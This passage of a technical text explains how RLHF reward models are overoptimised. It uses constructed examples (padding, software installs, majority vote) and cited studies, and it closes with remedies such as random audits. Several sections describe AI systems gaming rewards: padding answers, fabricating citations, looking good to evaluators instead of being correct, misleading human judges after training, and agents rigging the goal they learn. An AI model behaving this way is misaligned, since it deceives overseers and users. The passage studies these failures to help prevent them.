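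The fitting step treats the comparisons as fixed data, which is correct within a round because the overseer made them before the policy changed. The last step then applies the reward model to answers from a policy that keeps changing, and nobody judges those answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, compares this to *covariate shift*, where a model's inputs in use differ from those in its training data. The policy's new outputs can correct the reward model only if engineers collect more comparisons.

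### A reward model that sees only padding

In a constructed example, plain answers are always correct and worth 1. A padded answer is worth 1.2 if it is correct, because the padding adds useful detail, and 0 if it is wrong. The reward model's only input is whether an answer is padded, so it gives correct and wrong padded answers the same score.

At first, 10% of padded answers are wrong, so padded answers are worth 1.08 on average, which justifies the higher score for padding. Suppose training the policy then raises the share of padded answers that are wrong to 50%, which lowers their average value to 0.6. The table shows what a reward model would learn at each stage if overseers chose between answers with the Bradley–Terry probabilities given by the answers' true values.

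| Share of padded answers that are wrong | Average value of a padded answer | How often padded beats plain | Fitted score advantage of padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.08 | 52.2% | +0.09 |
| 17.7% | 0.99 | 50.0% | 0 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 40.9% | −0.37 |

If the starting policy pads half its answers and β is 0.01, an advantage of 0.09 is enough to make the trained policy pad more than 99.9% of its answers.

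The rise in wrong answers is a further assumption. An exact optimiser would make every padded answer more likely by the same factor, so 10% of them would still be wrong. But the score doesn't penalise wrong answers, so nothing corrects the policy if its accuracy falls during training.

If engineers freeze the reward model after the first round, it keeps rewarding padding. The policy earns nearly the highest possible score while the average value of its answers falls from 1.04 to 0.6.

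If engineers refit the reward model to comparisons between the new padded answers and plain ones, it switches from rewarding padding to penalising it. This is an improvement, but it may not last. Suppose they restart the policy from its original version each round, and 10% of its padded answers are wrong again whenever the score discourages padding. A reward model fitted only to the latest batch would then alternate indefinitely between rewarding padding in one round and penalising it in the next.

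Pooling the batches slows the cycle but doesn't end it. If each batch has the same number of padded answers, the share of wrong answers among those pooled is 30% after the second batch and stays above 17.7% until the sixth. The reward model then rewards padding again, and in the long run it does so in about one round in five. Like the seller who occasionally charges the high price, this learner can't settle, because no single score for padding is right for both kinds of padded answer.

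The worst case is when the policy pads every answer and engineers compare only its own answers. Every pair then contains two padded answers with equal scores, so the reward model predicts a 50% chance that either is preferred, whatever score it gives to padding. Every score for padding fits the comparisons equally well, including the one the old reward model gave. If engineers continue training from the old reward model, it keeps rewarding padding and the policy keeps padding. To find out that plain answers are better, they would have to include some in the comparisons.

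More reliable overseers wouldn't necessarily help. If they always pick the better answer and 30% of padded answers are wrong, padded answers win 70% of comparisons with plain ones. The reward model then scores padded answers 0.85 points higher, although they are worth only 0.84 on average. Each comparison records which answer is better but not by how much, so many small gains from padding outweigh a few large losses.

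Researchers have found similar shortcuts in real systems. In a case study in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose proxy score rose from −0.5 to 1.7 during training while its true reward stayed near zero. The model's answers grew by 87 words on average, and many reached the length limit.

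### Low error on the data, high regret for the policy

The padding reward model makes large errors on its own training data because it can't distinguish correct padded answers from wrong ones. Even a reward model that is accurate on almost all its data can lead to a bad policy. Theorists measure the damage as *regret*, which is how far the trained policy falls short of the best one.

In another constructed example, the starting policy's answers are worth 1, except for one in 10,000 that is worth 0. The reward model scores the ordinary answers correctly but gives the rare kind a 2. Its mean squared error on the starting policy's answers is only 0.0004. Yet a policy that maximises the score alone would write only the rare kind, so every answer would be worth 0.

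With a KL penalty, the result depends sharply on the penalty's weight, β. About 1.5% of the trained policy's answers are of the rare kind when β is 0.2, and about 69% are when β is 0.1.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, work out what would rule this out. Their theorem on RLHF has three conditions:

- On the starting policy's answers, the reward model's mean squared error is at most ε.
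- Its scores are bounded.
- No policy within a certain KL divergence of the starting policy makes any answer more than C times as likely as it was.

The regret is then at most a constant times C√ε, so halving the bound requires a fourfold reduction in error. In the example, a policy that writes only the rare answer makes it 10,000 times as likely, which outweighs the small error in the bound.

The padding example fails for the opposite reason. If the starting policy pads half its answers, wrong padded answers make up 5% of the total before training and 50% after, so C is only 10. But the reward model can't tell wrong padded answers from correct ones, so its mean squared error on the original data can't fall below about 0.065, however many comparisons engineers collect.

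Song and colleagues also prove that in *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), fitting the data accurately doesn't control what the policy does outside that data. DPO trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, treating the policy's own probabilities as implicit scores. Suppose there are three possible answers and the starting policy only ever produces two of them. The implicit scores can be almost exactly right for those two while the trained policy gives some probability to the third. The KL divergence from the starting policy is then infinite, which makes the penalised objective infinitely bad. This is due to the penalty, since the theorem keeps true rewards bounded, and the third answer might be a good one.

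Limited data can lead to a poor policy even when the reward model's class contains the true reward. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study true rewards that are a weighted sum of known features. They prove that the fitted weights converge to the true ones, but only under a measure of error that discounts differences between answers that are rare in the data. A policy that picks the top-scoring answer tends to pick answers whose scores are too high by chance. They also show that, for any number of comparisons above one, there are problems where this policy's expected reward is at least 0.1 below the best policy's.

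Their remedy is *pessimism*, which lowers the scores of answers that the data represent poorly. If the data cover what the best policy does, the pessimistic policy's regret shrinks as one over the square root of the number of comparisons. In our example, pessimism would protect against the rare answer, since almost no comparisons involve it, but would do little about padding, which is common in the data.

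### Measuring overoptimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as a policy is optimised harder against a reward model. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they treated the scores from a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the true scores. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and held back a tenth for validation. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the rest and optimised policies against them.

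The gold score first rose and then fell, a pattern that Gao and colleagues call *overoptimisation*. They wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and fitted the gold score with two formulas:

- With *best-of-n sampling*, where the policy writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the gold score follows d(α − βd).
- With reinforcement learning, it follows d(α − β log d).

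α and β are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and all the improvement is gone at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, then confirmed it on new results up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A KL penalty only made training stop sooner and didn't raise the gold score at any given KL divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

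The fall in the gold score must involve some error other than independent, normally distributed noise in the reward model's score, such as a feature that stops indicating quality once the policy is optimized for it. If independent, normal noise were the only error, choosing outputs with higher scores would always raise the true value on average, though by less than the score rose.

DPO has the same problem, even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that Gao and colleagues' formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score.

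How far engineers can safely push a policy should depend on how many comparisons they have. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain grows roughly like

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. Their theory treats the true values of different answers as independent draws from a normal distribution, so each comparison is informative only about the two answers in it. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of that many draws exceeds the average by about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations. The KL limit should therefore grow with the logarithm of M. If engineers double the number of comparisons, they can raise the limit by only about 0.7.

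Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for √M. log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, but √log M fit better for the larger reward models when the labels contained no noise. The returns to more data are therefore small, since √log M grows by only about 40% when the number of comparisons, M, grows 500-fold across the experiment's range.

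These are the gains at the best stopping point, which Aouad and colleagues found using the gold scores. Engineers who have only the reward model can't identify it. The experiments also used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled answers, so they don't show that the same law holds when reinforcement learning changes the policy.

### What repeated retraining achieves

Wolf and colleagues ran the whole loop four times. A gold model with 7 billion parameters supplied the judgements, the policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. In each round, they collected comparisons on 1,000 prompts, using answers from the latest policy. They repeated the experiment with eight random seeds for nearly every method.

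After one round of training, policies whose KL divergence exceeded about 200 collapsed to negative gold scores. After four rounds, the gold score stayed positive even at that divergence. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score narrowed with each round, but gains levelled off after the third, and some overoptimisation remained with every method tested.

The best results came from training each reward model on all the comparisons so far and restarting the policy from its original version. Part of this advantage could come from having more data. But reward models trained only on the latest batch did much better than the first-round model despite having no more comparisons, so judging the new policy's answers also helped.

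Restarting the policy also mattered. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy instead, it overoptimised again in the second round and didn't recover, with an average gold score no higher than zero in the third and fourth. By then its answers had also become less varied, so training had fewer alternatives to reinforce. A better reward model can correct the scores, but training can reinforce good answers only if the policy sometimes produces them.

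Wolf and colleagues found that their reward models mostly improved over four rounds of retraining, though they mention that retraining could produce a recurring cycle of overoptimisation in different forms. Their reward models could use many features of an answer, unlike the one whose only feature is padding, so they could learn about new failures without giving up what they had learned before. Four rounds with small models aren't enough to show whether the improvement would continue.

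Combining several reward models is another possible safeguard. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) studies this for policies trained against fixed reward models. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, averaging the reward models from successive rounds did no better than using the latest one when the models were small, but it helped more when they were larger. An ensemble can detect errors when its members give different scores. If the only input to every member is whether an answer is padded, and all are trained on the same comparisons, they will all give the same wrong score.

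*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) proposes that reward models improve themselves using the policy's outputs. Its supporting proof assumes that further optimisation raises the reward model's squared error on those outputs. The measurements above make this assumption plausible.

### Agents that influence what reward they learn

In the loop described so far, each round trains the policy only on the current reward model's score. The policy's answers affect the next reward model, but training gives the policy no incentive to make high scores easier to get from that model. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that do have this incentive, because they learn their reward and pursue it at the same time.

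Their example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whatever goal the parent names. A child with the banker's goal can earn 10, while one with the doctor's goal can earn only 1. What matters is how the parents' answers are related:

- If the parents always agree, asking either of them reveals a fact that the child can't change. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process *uninfluenceable*.
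- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the choice of parent doesn't change the odds but can change the answer. This process is *unriggable* but still influenceable.
- If the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses its own goal by choosing whom to ask. This process is *riggable*.

A learning process is unriggable if the agent's policy can't change the expected reward function it will learn. The expected reward function is then a martingale, like a Bayesian learner's belief from its own point of view. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable one can still go badly wrong. Suppose an agent wants to win a chess game, a coin toss will decide its colour, and it can reverse its goal before the toss. If it does, each colour is still equally likely to be the one it wants to win, so the expected reward function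 doesn't change. The agent will choose to reverse its goal because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on the career example in a small grid, where each move carried a penalty of 0.1 and the mother's answer counted as correct. They compared a standard agent with a *counterfactual* agent, whose goal was the one it would have learned if it had followed a fixed default policy of going to the mother.

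| What the parents will say | What the standard agent does | Reward by its own reckoning | Correct reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the banker's prize | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the banker's prize | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer, and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

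In the first case, the agent makes a detour to hear an answer it could already predict, because it adopts the banker's goal only after hearing the answer. The detour reduces its reward under both possible goals. In the second case, the agent avoids asking because an agent that hasn't asked gives each goal half weight, so the banker's prize still counts for 5.

These agents fail because a rule lets their actions determine what counts as success. Better predictions wouldn't fix them. In the first two cases their model of the world is already correct, since they know exactly what each parent will say. A padding policy that keeps a wrong reward model in place has no incentive to influence what counts as success, and engineers can correct the reward model with better comparisons.

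The counterfactual remedy removes the incentive by making the goal depend on something the agent can't affect. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent told to maximise the reward that people would have written down an hour later if they had never switched it on. The agent can still write its own note, but that note gives it no information about what they would have written. The remedy is hard to apply because engineers must define the default policy and the agent must work out what would have happened under it. Armstrong and colleagues also note that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. Engineers who want to keep correcting an agent's goal therefore can't easily rule out that the agent will try to influence those corrections.

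### When fixed data are enough

The original comparisons can be enough, without new ones, if they cover the trained policy's outputs, the policy hasn't changed too much, and the reward model's class can represent the judgements.

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that DPO's solution can be arbitrary on outputs that the policy behind the data never produces. More generally, *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) states that when a learner has limited recorded decisions and no further interaction, a guarantee requires the data to cover enough of the situations and actions that matter to the target policy.

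To check coverage, engineers can sample answers from the trained policy and divide each answer's probability under that policy by its probability under the policy that produced the data. Very large ratios suggest poor coverage. But a reward model can sometimes generalise correctly to new answers, so the ratios may be too pessimistic. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) gives a coefficient that allows for this. It is the largest ratio, over all the reward models in the class, of a model's error on the trained policy's answers to its error on the data. Engineers can't compute it exactly without knowing the true rewards.

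A more direct check is to have overseers judge a small sample of the trained policy's answers. In the padding example, the reward model predicts that padded answers will beat plain ones 52% of the time, but after training they win only 41%. With 200 comparisons, the gap would be about three standard errors. This check needs new data, but far less than retraining would. The sample has to include plain answers, since comparisons between padded ones can't test the score for padding.

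Engineers can measure how much the policy has changed by estimating its KL divergence from the old policy on a sample of the new policy's answers. No single limit is safe for every method, because reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare methods. Engineers can set a limit for their own method by having overseers judge samples from several stages of training and stopping where quality peaks.

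A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee that every answer's probability has changed little. If the divergence is 0.1, an answer that the new policy gives 1% of the time could have been about 22,000 times rarer under the old one. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that when the reward model's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme errors are not very rare, a policy can get an arbitrarily high score with almost no KL divergence while its answers are no better than before. Suppose the reward model overrates one answer in a million by 1,000 points. A policy that gives such answers one time in a thousand raises its average score by about a point, with a KL divergence of only 0.006.

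Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can make the trained policy's true value as high as we like. To see which case applies, they examined the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of sampled texts, and searched for texts with unusually high scores. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. The highest-scoring text they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13, for a gain of less than 0.03.

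Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, but the condition also requires errors to be independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues think they probably aren't in practice. They certainly aren't in the padding example, where the reward model overrates exactly the answers that are worth nothing. Moving from a policy that pads half its answers, with 10% of the padded ones wrong, to one that pads every answer, with 50% wrong, is a KL divergence of only about 1.2, so no ordinary KL limit would prevent it.

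Whether the reward model's class contains the true reward therefore needs a separate check. Much of the theory assumes that it does. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025), for example, assumes that the class contains the true reward and that judgements follow the Bradley–Terry model, both when the data are fixed and when the policy collects more.

Engineers can test the Bradley–Terry assumption by comparing three answers in pairs. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the assumption implies that the odds multiply, so A should beat C about 69% of the time. If overseers are instead evenly split between A and C, no set of scores can fit all three results.

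Engineers can also look for differences that affect overseers' choices but not the reward model's predictions. The padding reward model predicts an even split between a correct padded answer and a wrong padded one, but overseers would choose the correct answer 77% of the time. With a hundred such pairs, the gap would be more than five standard errors. The original data already contain these pairs, because 10% of the padded answers were wrong. Engineers could therefore find the fault before training the policy, if they thought to sort the answers by correctness and the overseers could recognise wrong answers.

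## Human and AI overseers who learn from a system's outputs

Now suppose that the overseers can't recognise a wrong padded answer. They value every padded answer at 1.2 and every plain one at 1, so padded answers win 55% of comparisons however many of them are wrong. The reward model learns an advantage of 0.2 for padding, and retraining gives the same figure each round, even if half the padded answers are wrong and their true average value is 0.6. New judgements agree perfectly with the reward model, so a test of its fit doesn't detect the error.

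An overseer can also grow more confident this way. Suppose she assumes she would notice a wrong answer, and counts the ones she finds. After 1,000 padded answers she has found none, so she concludes that errors are very rare. Her model class leaves out errors she can't see, and her record will always support it because those errors never enter her count.

Overseers who catch only some of the errors may be good enough. If half the padded answers are wrong, the reward model starts to penalize padding once overseers catch about 35% of the wrong ones. The share they catch may change as the policy trains on their judgements.

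### Evaluators who see part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study evaluators who see only part of what an AI system did and fill in the rest from their beliefs. Let G(s) be the true value of a complete history s. An evaluator who sees the observation o gives each possible history a probability B(s | o), and values the observation at

V(o) = Σ B(s | o) · G(s).

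She then chooses between observations with Bradley–Terry probabilities based on these values. Standard RLHF treats her choices as judgements of the complete histories. If each history always produces the same observation, the reward model therefore learns V, up to a constant, instead of G when given unlimited comparisons. The policy then learns to produce histories that look good.

Partial observation alone doesn't cause an error. Lang and colleagues show that if the evaluator knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly about it, the average apparent value would equal the average true value. An overseer who knew that half the padded answers were wrong would value each one at 0.6, even if she couldn't tell which ones were wrong. In practice, evaluators don't know the policy, and training keeps changing it.

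A history's *overestimation* is the amount by which its apparent value exceeds its true value, or zero if it doesn't. *Underestimation* is the reverse. Lang and colleagues compare the trained policy with a truly optimal one and define two failures:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the trained policy looks better than the optimal one, and evaluators overestimate it more on average.
- **Overjustification:** evaluators underestimate the trained policy less, but it is truly worse. It pays too much to make a good impression.

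Neither definition requires the system to intend anything. Lang and colleagues prove that if the trained policy isn't truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy doesn't look optimal, at least one of the two failures must occur. The proof uses the fact that apparent value minus true value equals overestimation minus underestimation. The trained policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the optimal one, so its overestimation must be higher, its underestimation lower, or both.

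A constructed version of one of their examples shows both failures. An assistant tries to install a software package, which works half the time. The user's payoff is 1 if the package works and 0 if it is missing. The normal log records failures but stays empty after a success, so an empty log could also mean that the assistant never tried. A detailed log records everything, but reading it reduces the user's payoff by 0.1. When the evaluator sees an empty log, she assigns probability p to the package being installed.

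| What the assistant does | True average value | Apparent average value |
|---|---|---|
| Installs with the normal log | 0.5 | 0.5p |
| Installs with the detailed log | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Does nothing | 0 | p |

If p is above 0.4, doing nothing looks best, which is deceptive inflation. If p is below 0.4, the detailed log looks best, which is overjustification. Installing with the normal log is truly best, but it doesn't look best for any value of p.

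### Working back from judgements to values

Engineers who know what evaluators believe can sometimes recover the true values. Suppose p is 0.9 and the evaluator values an empty log at 0.9. If other comparisons show that a missing package is worth 0, then a successful installation must be worth 0.9/0.9 = 1. Engineers can then train the assistant to install with the normal log. Without those comparisons, the same judgement would also fit a success worth 0 and a missing package worth 9.

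Under Lang and colleagues' general condition, comparisons determine the true values up to an added constant exactly when any other possible change in the values would alter at least one of the evaluator's expected values. They call what the comparisons leave undetermined the *ambiguity*. When there is none, small errors in the engineers' account of the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the recovered values. In our example, engineers who took p to be 0.8 would value a success at 1.125 and still choose the right action.

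In four simulated cases, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the comparisons in that case didn't determine the values.

The method assumes that engineers know the evaluator's probability for every complete history, but people don't form beliefs in such detail. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume instead that people think in terms of *features*, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. In a 2017 experiment, evaluators watching a video sometimes approved of a hand that was only in front of the ball. If engineers know that the evaluators thought the hand had grasped the ball, they can treat the approval as evidence that grasping is good.

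In this theory, a history's true value is the sum of its features' strengths, each multiplied by how much the evaluator cares about that feature. She judges the history using the same weights, but with the strengths she believes are present. Lang and Forré call a model of her beliefs *complete* if her judgements, together with the model, determine the value of every possible history. This holds, for instance, if every possible combination of features is a weighted sum of combinations she has believed she saw.

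In the padding example, the two features could be correctness, worth 1, and useful detail, worth 0.2. The overseers believe that every padded answer has both. If they also judge plain answers, including some they can see are wrong, engineers can infer both weights from their choices. The engineers could then calculate that a wrong padded answer is worth 0, although the overseers valued every padded answer at 1.2. They would still need another way to find out which padded answers are wrong.

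They would also need to know which features the overseers have in mind. Lang and Forré show that a substitute for the true belief model can be enough if it can represent every set of values and judgements that the true model allows. They suggest building one from the internal features of large AI models, but their work is theoretical and they don't test this on real evaluators.

### Evaluators' accuracy before and after training

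*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people judged a model's outputs before and after the model was trained. In one task, 35 people with experience of reading and question-answering were given a question about a long passage and had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. The model supplied an answer and an argument for it. In the other task, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could write and run their own tests. Each task used 250 questions and a model with 7 billion parameters.

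Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the passages, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, which resembled the checks people made in a pilot study.

| Task and training reward | Evaluators' error rate before | After | Wrong outputs they accepted before | After |
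|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of outputs that evaluators approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after the model's training, while the share that were correct barely rose. When training used the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than they would have by guessing. They were trying at least as hard as before, since they spent the full three minutes on the passages and slightly longer than before on the programs.

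The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they don't just reflect a change in which questions it failed. In the first row, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators caught fell from 59% to about 35%. In the padding example, if half the padded answers are wrong, a fall of that size would shift the reward model from penalising padding to treating it as neutral.

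When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the model became more accurate, and its wrong outputs misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the damage. But the researchers didn't train on these evaluators' own judgements or repeat the loop, so the study doesn't show whether evaluators would have adapted over several rounds. The models were also small by current standards, and the evaluators had little time.

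Later work found a similar gap between approval and benefit. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 200 people used shopping assistants to choose products with a required feature. Those whose assistant had been trained on immediate ratings rated it 3.74 out of 5 on average before they learned whether their purchase had the feature, and 2.65 afterwards. They averaged −0.16 on a scale where buying nothing scores 0 and buying an unsuitable product scores −1, which is worse than if they had all bought nothing. The ratings used in training came from a language model playing the customer.

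*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that more than 80% of answers received the top rating after RLHF. In its shopping benchmark, all four kinds of misleading language it tracked became more frequent, including empty rhetoric and unverified claims.

It is harder to show that the reward causes such changes in models that companies have already released. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) compares models at different stages of training and finds that models from later stages fabricate more citations, especially when the prompt asks for sources. A simple score based on how an answer looks would reward this, but models that follow instructions more readily might also invent sources when asked, even without a reward. Researchers would have to change the reward itself to separate the two explanations.

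Developers often publish too little for outsiders to judge how reliable their human feedback was. According to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), most major papers on RLHF don't report how often their evaluators agreed. Even high agreement wouldn't show that the feedback was reliable, because evaluators can agree while all missing the same errors.

### AI judges and outputs like their own

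Developers increasingly use language models as judges because they are cheaper and faster than people. Many studies have found that these judges prefer their own outputs, but this preference is hard to measure because a good model's answers may deserve higher scores, and a weak judge may approve its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) controls for answer quality by comparing the score a judge gives its own answer with a more trustworthy reference judgement of the same answer. For hard questions, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a stricter baseline, which is how often the judge prefers wrong answers by a similarly capable model. If the judge doesn't prefer its own wrong answers more often than that, poor judgement is enough to explain the result.

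Some self-preference remains when studies compare how different judges rate the same answer. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges ranked it. Revealing which model had written each answer reduced the bias by only about 8%, so the preference didn't depend on telling judges which answers were theirs.

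Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found no such preference when judges scored selections, rather than written text, without knowing who had made them. When the selections were labelled, judges raised the scores of those labelled as their own and lowered the scores of those labelled as another's, regardless of who had made them. The two studies are compatible if judges in blind tests respond to familiar writing, which selections don't contain. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites earlier work that links self-preference to the familiarity of the text.

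*Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes evidence that AI judges also favour other models from their own family, and even unrelated models that behave similarly. Engineers who replace a model's self-evaluation with a judge from the same developer may therefore remove only part of the bias.

A constructed example shows how self-preference could sustain itself. Suppose answers in style B are better than those in style A by 0.1 points. A judge that writes a share x of its own answers in style A adds a familiarity bonus of 0.4 × (x − 0.5) to that style's score, so it prefers A whenever x is above 0.75. If engineers repeatedly train a policy on the judge's scores and make that policy the next judge, the model ends up writing only in style A if x starts above 0.75 and only in style B if x starts below it. A fixed judge that used both styles equally would always favour B.

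### Training on majority vote

For problems with a definite answer, engineers can also base the reward on a model's own answers without asking it to judge them. They have the model answer the same problem many times and reward each attempt that matches the most common answer. This often works at first because the most common answer is right more often than a single attempt.

We can calculate the effect with the KL-penalised solution from the previous section, using the latest policy as the starting point in each round. The reward is 1 for the majority answer and 0 for the rest, so each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). In the constructed case below, β is 1 and the model initially gives its most common answer to each of ten problems 60% of the time. That answer is right for seven problems and wrong for the other three, where the remaining 40% of attempts are right.

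| Round | Agreement with the majority | Accuracy on all ten problems | Accuracy on the three problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| 1 | 80% | 62% | 20% |
| 2 | 92% | 67% | 8% |
| 3 | 97% | 69% | 3% |
| Limit | 100% | 70% | 0% |

Overall accuracy rises while the model unlearns the right answers to three problems. It can't rise above 70%, the share of problems on which the original majority was right. Once the model gives only one answer to each problem, the reward no longer changes its answers, whether they are right or wrong.

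He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove this convergence, assuming that the majority answer doesn't change and that each update makes it more common. They also trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, using its own confidence as the reward. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference for a right or wrong answer. In the other three, it changed whether the model's top answer was correct.

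Accuracy levels off in this calculation, but Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* that it can also collapse. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model by rewarding answers that matched the majority vote among its 32 attempts at each problem. With two sets of mathematics problems, the model's best accuracy on separate tests matched that from training with the correct answers. With a third, harder set of about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three quarters of what training with correct answers eventually achieved. It then fell sharply as the majority-vote reward jumped.

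By then, the model was giving nearly the same final answer to every problem. The calculation above does not account for this because it treats each problem separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. Giving one answer to every problem earns the full reward and can be easier to learn than solving new problems. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that answered "0" to both a chemistry problem and a mechanics problem and received full reward each time, although it had worked out the correct answers in its reasoning.

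The size of the training set affects whether the model collapses. He and colleagues saw no collapse with 128 problems or fewer, but consistently saw it with 512 or more. Even when they chose 32 problems on which the model's initial majority answer was almost always wrong, the model improved on other tests. They suggest that on a small set, the model adjusts to the particular problems without changing its general behaviour. Shafayat and colleagues delayed the collapse on their large set by using only the easiest third of the problems, which they could identify from how often the model's attempts agreed.

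Rewarding a model's confidence directly doesn't avoid the problem. He et al. compared majority vote with four confidence-based rewards, and performance rose and then fell with all of them. Rewarding the total probability of an answer led to very short answers, while rewarding low uncertainty per word led to repetition. Majority vote was among the slowest to degrade, but even with the most stable settings they tested, performance still collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Damage to other skills also varies. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that after a model trained on majority vote collapsed in mathematics, it did about as well on other tasks as it had before.

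Newer methods are designed to detect unreliable votes, for example by intervening when correct answers start to disappear. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that such safeguards reduce the bias but still tie the reward to the model's own answers.

### Breaking the loop

The remedies act at different points between the system's outputs and its next round of training.

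| Remedy | Link it cuts | Main cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently checked answers | From how an output looks to its reward | Reference answers, thorough tests or experts | A right answer can rest on bad reasoning |
| Randomly chosen audits | From how an output looks to whether anyone checks it | Expert time on a sample | Rare errors escape, and auditors may miss what overseers miss |
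| Overseers not trained on the system's outputs | From the system to its overseer | The overseer can't learn about new kinds of output | Its original errors remain |
| Evidence withheld from training | From the evidence to the system | Checked data that engineers can't train on | Repeated use makes the evidence less independent |

Where independent checks are possible, they help the most, as Wen and colleagues' comparison with true correctness suggests. But they can take a lot of work. The correct answers for the passages came from three to five people working without a time limit, and many tasks have no agreed answer at all. Checking only the final answer can also miss flawed reasoning. *ContextRL* (2026) reports that, of about 230,000 responses produced in training, 8.9% reached the reference answer through flawed reasoning, according to an AI judge with extra context. Where a solution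 is much easier to check than to find, the check can be automatic. Preliminary evidence from He and colleagues suggests that rewards based on such checks keep improving a model without the usual collapse.

Audits apply expensive checks to a sample of answers. Engineers should choose the sample at random, because overseers who send only suspicious answers to experts will never send the wrong answers that fool them. If 10% of padded answers are wrong, auditing 29 of them at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If 1% are wrong, the same chance requires 299 audits.

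How engineers use the audits matters as much as how many they make. Suppose half the padded answers are wrong, and experts replace the overseers in 10% of comparisons. If engineers pool all the judgements, padded answers still win 53.6% of the time and the reward model still favours padding. Experts would have to make about 35% of the judgements to reverse this. But if engineers analyse the audits separately, 100 audited padded answers would give an average value of about 0.6, with a standard error of 0.06, which is enough to show that padded answers are worth less than plain ones and to correct the overseers' figure of 1.2. Lang and colleagues also mention combining cheap partial evaluations with expensive full ones, and cite research on the best balance.

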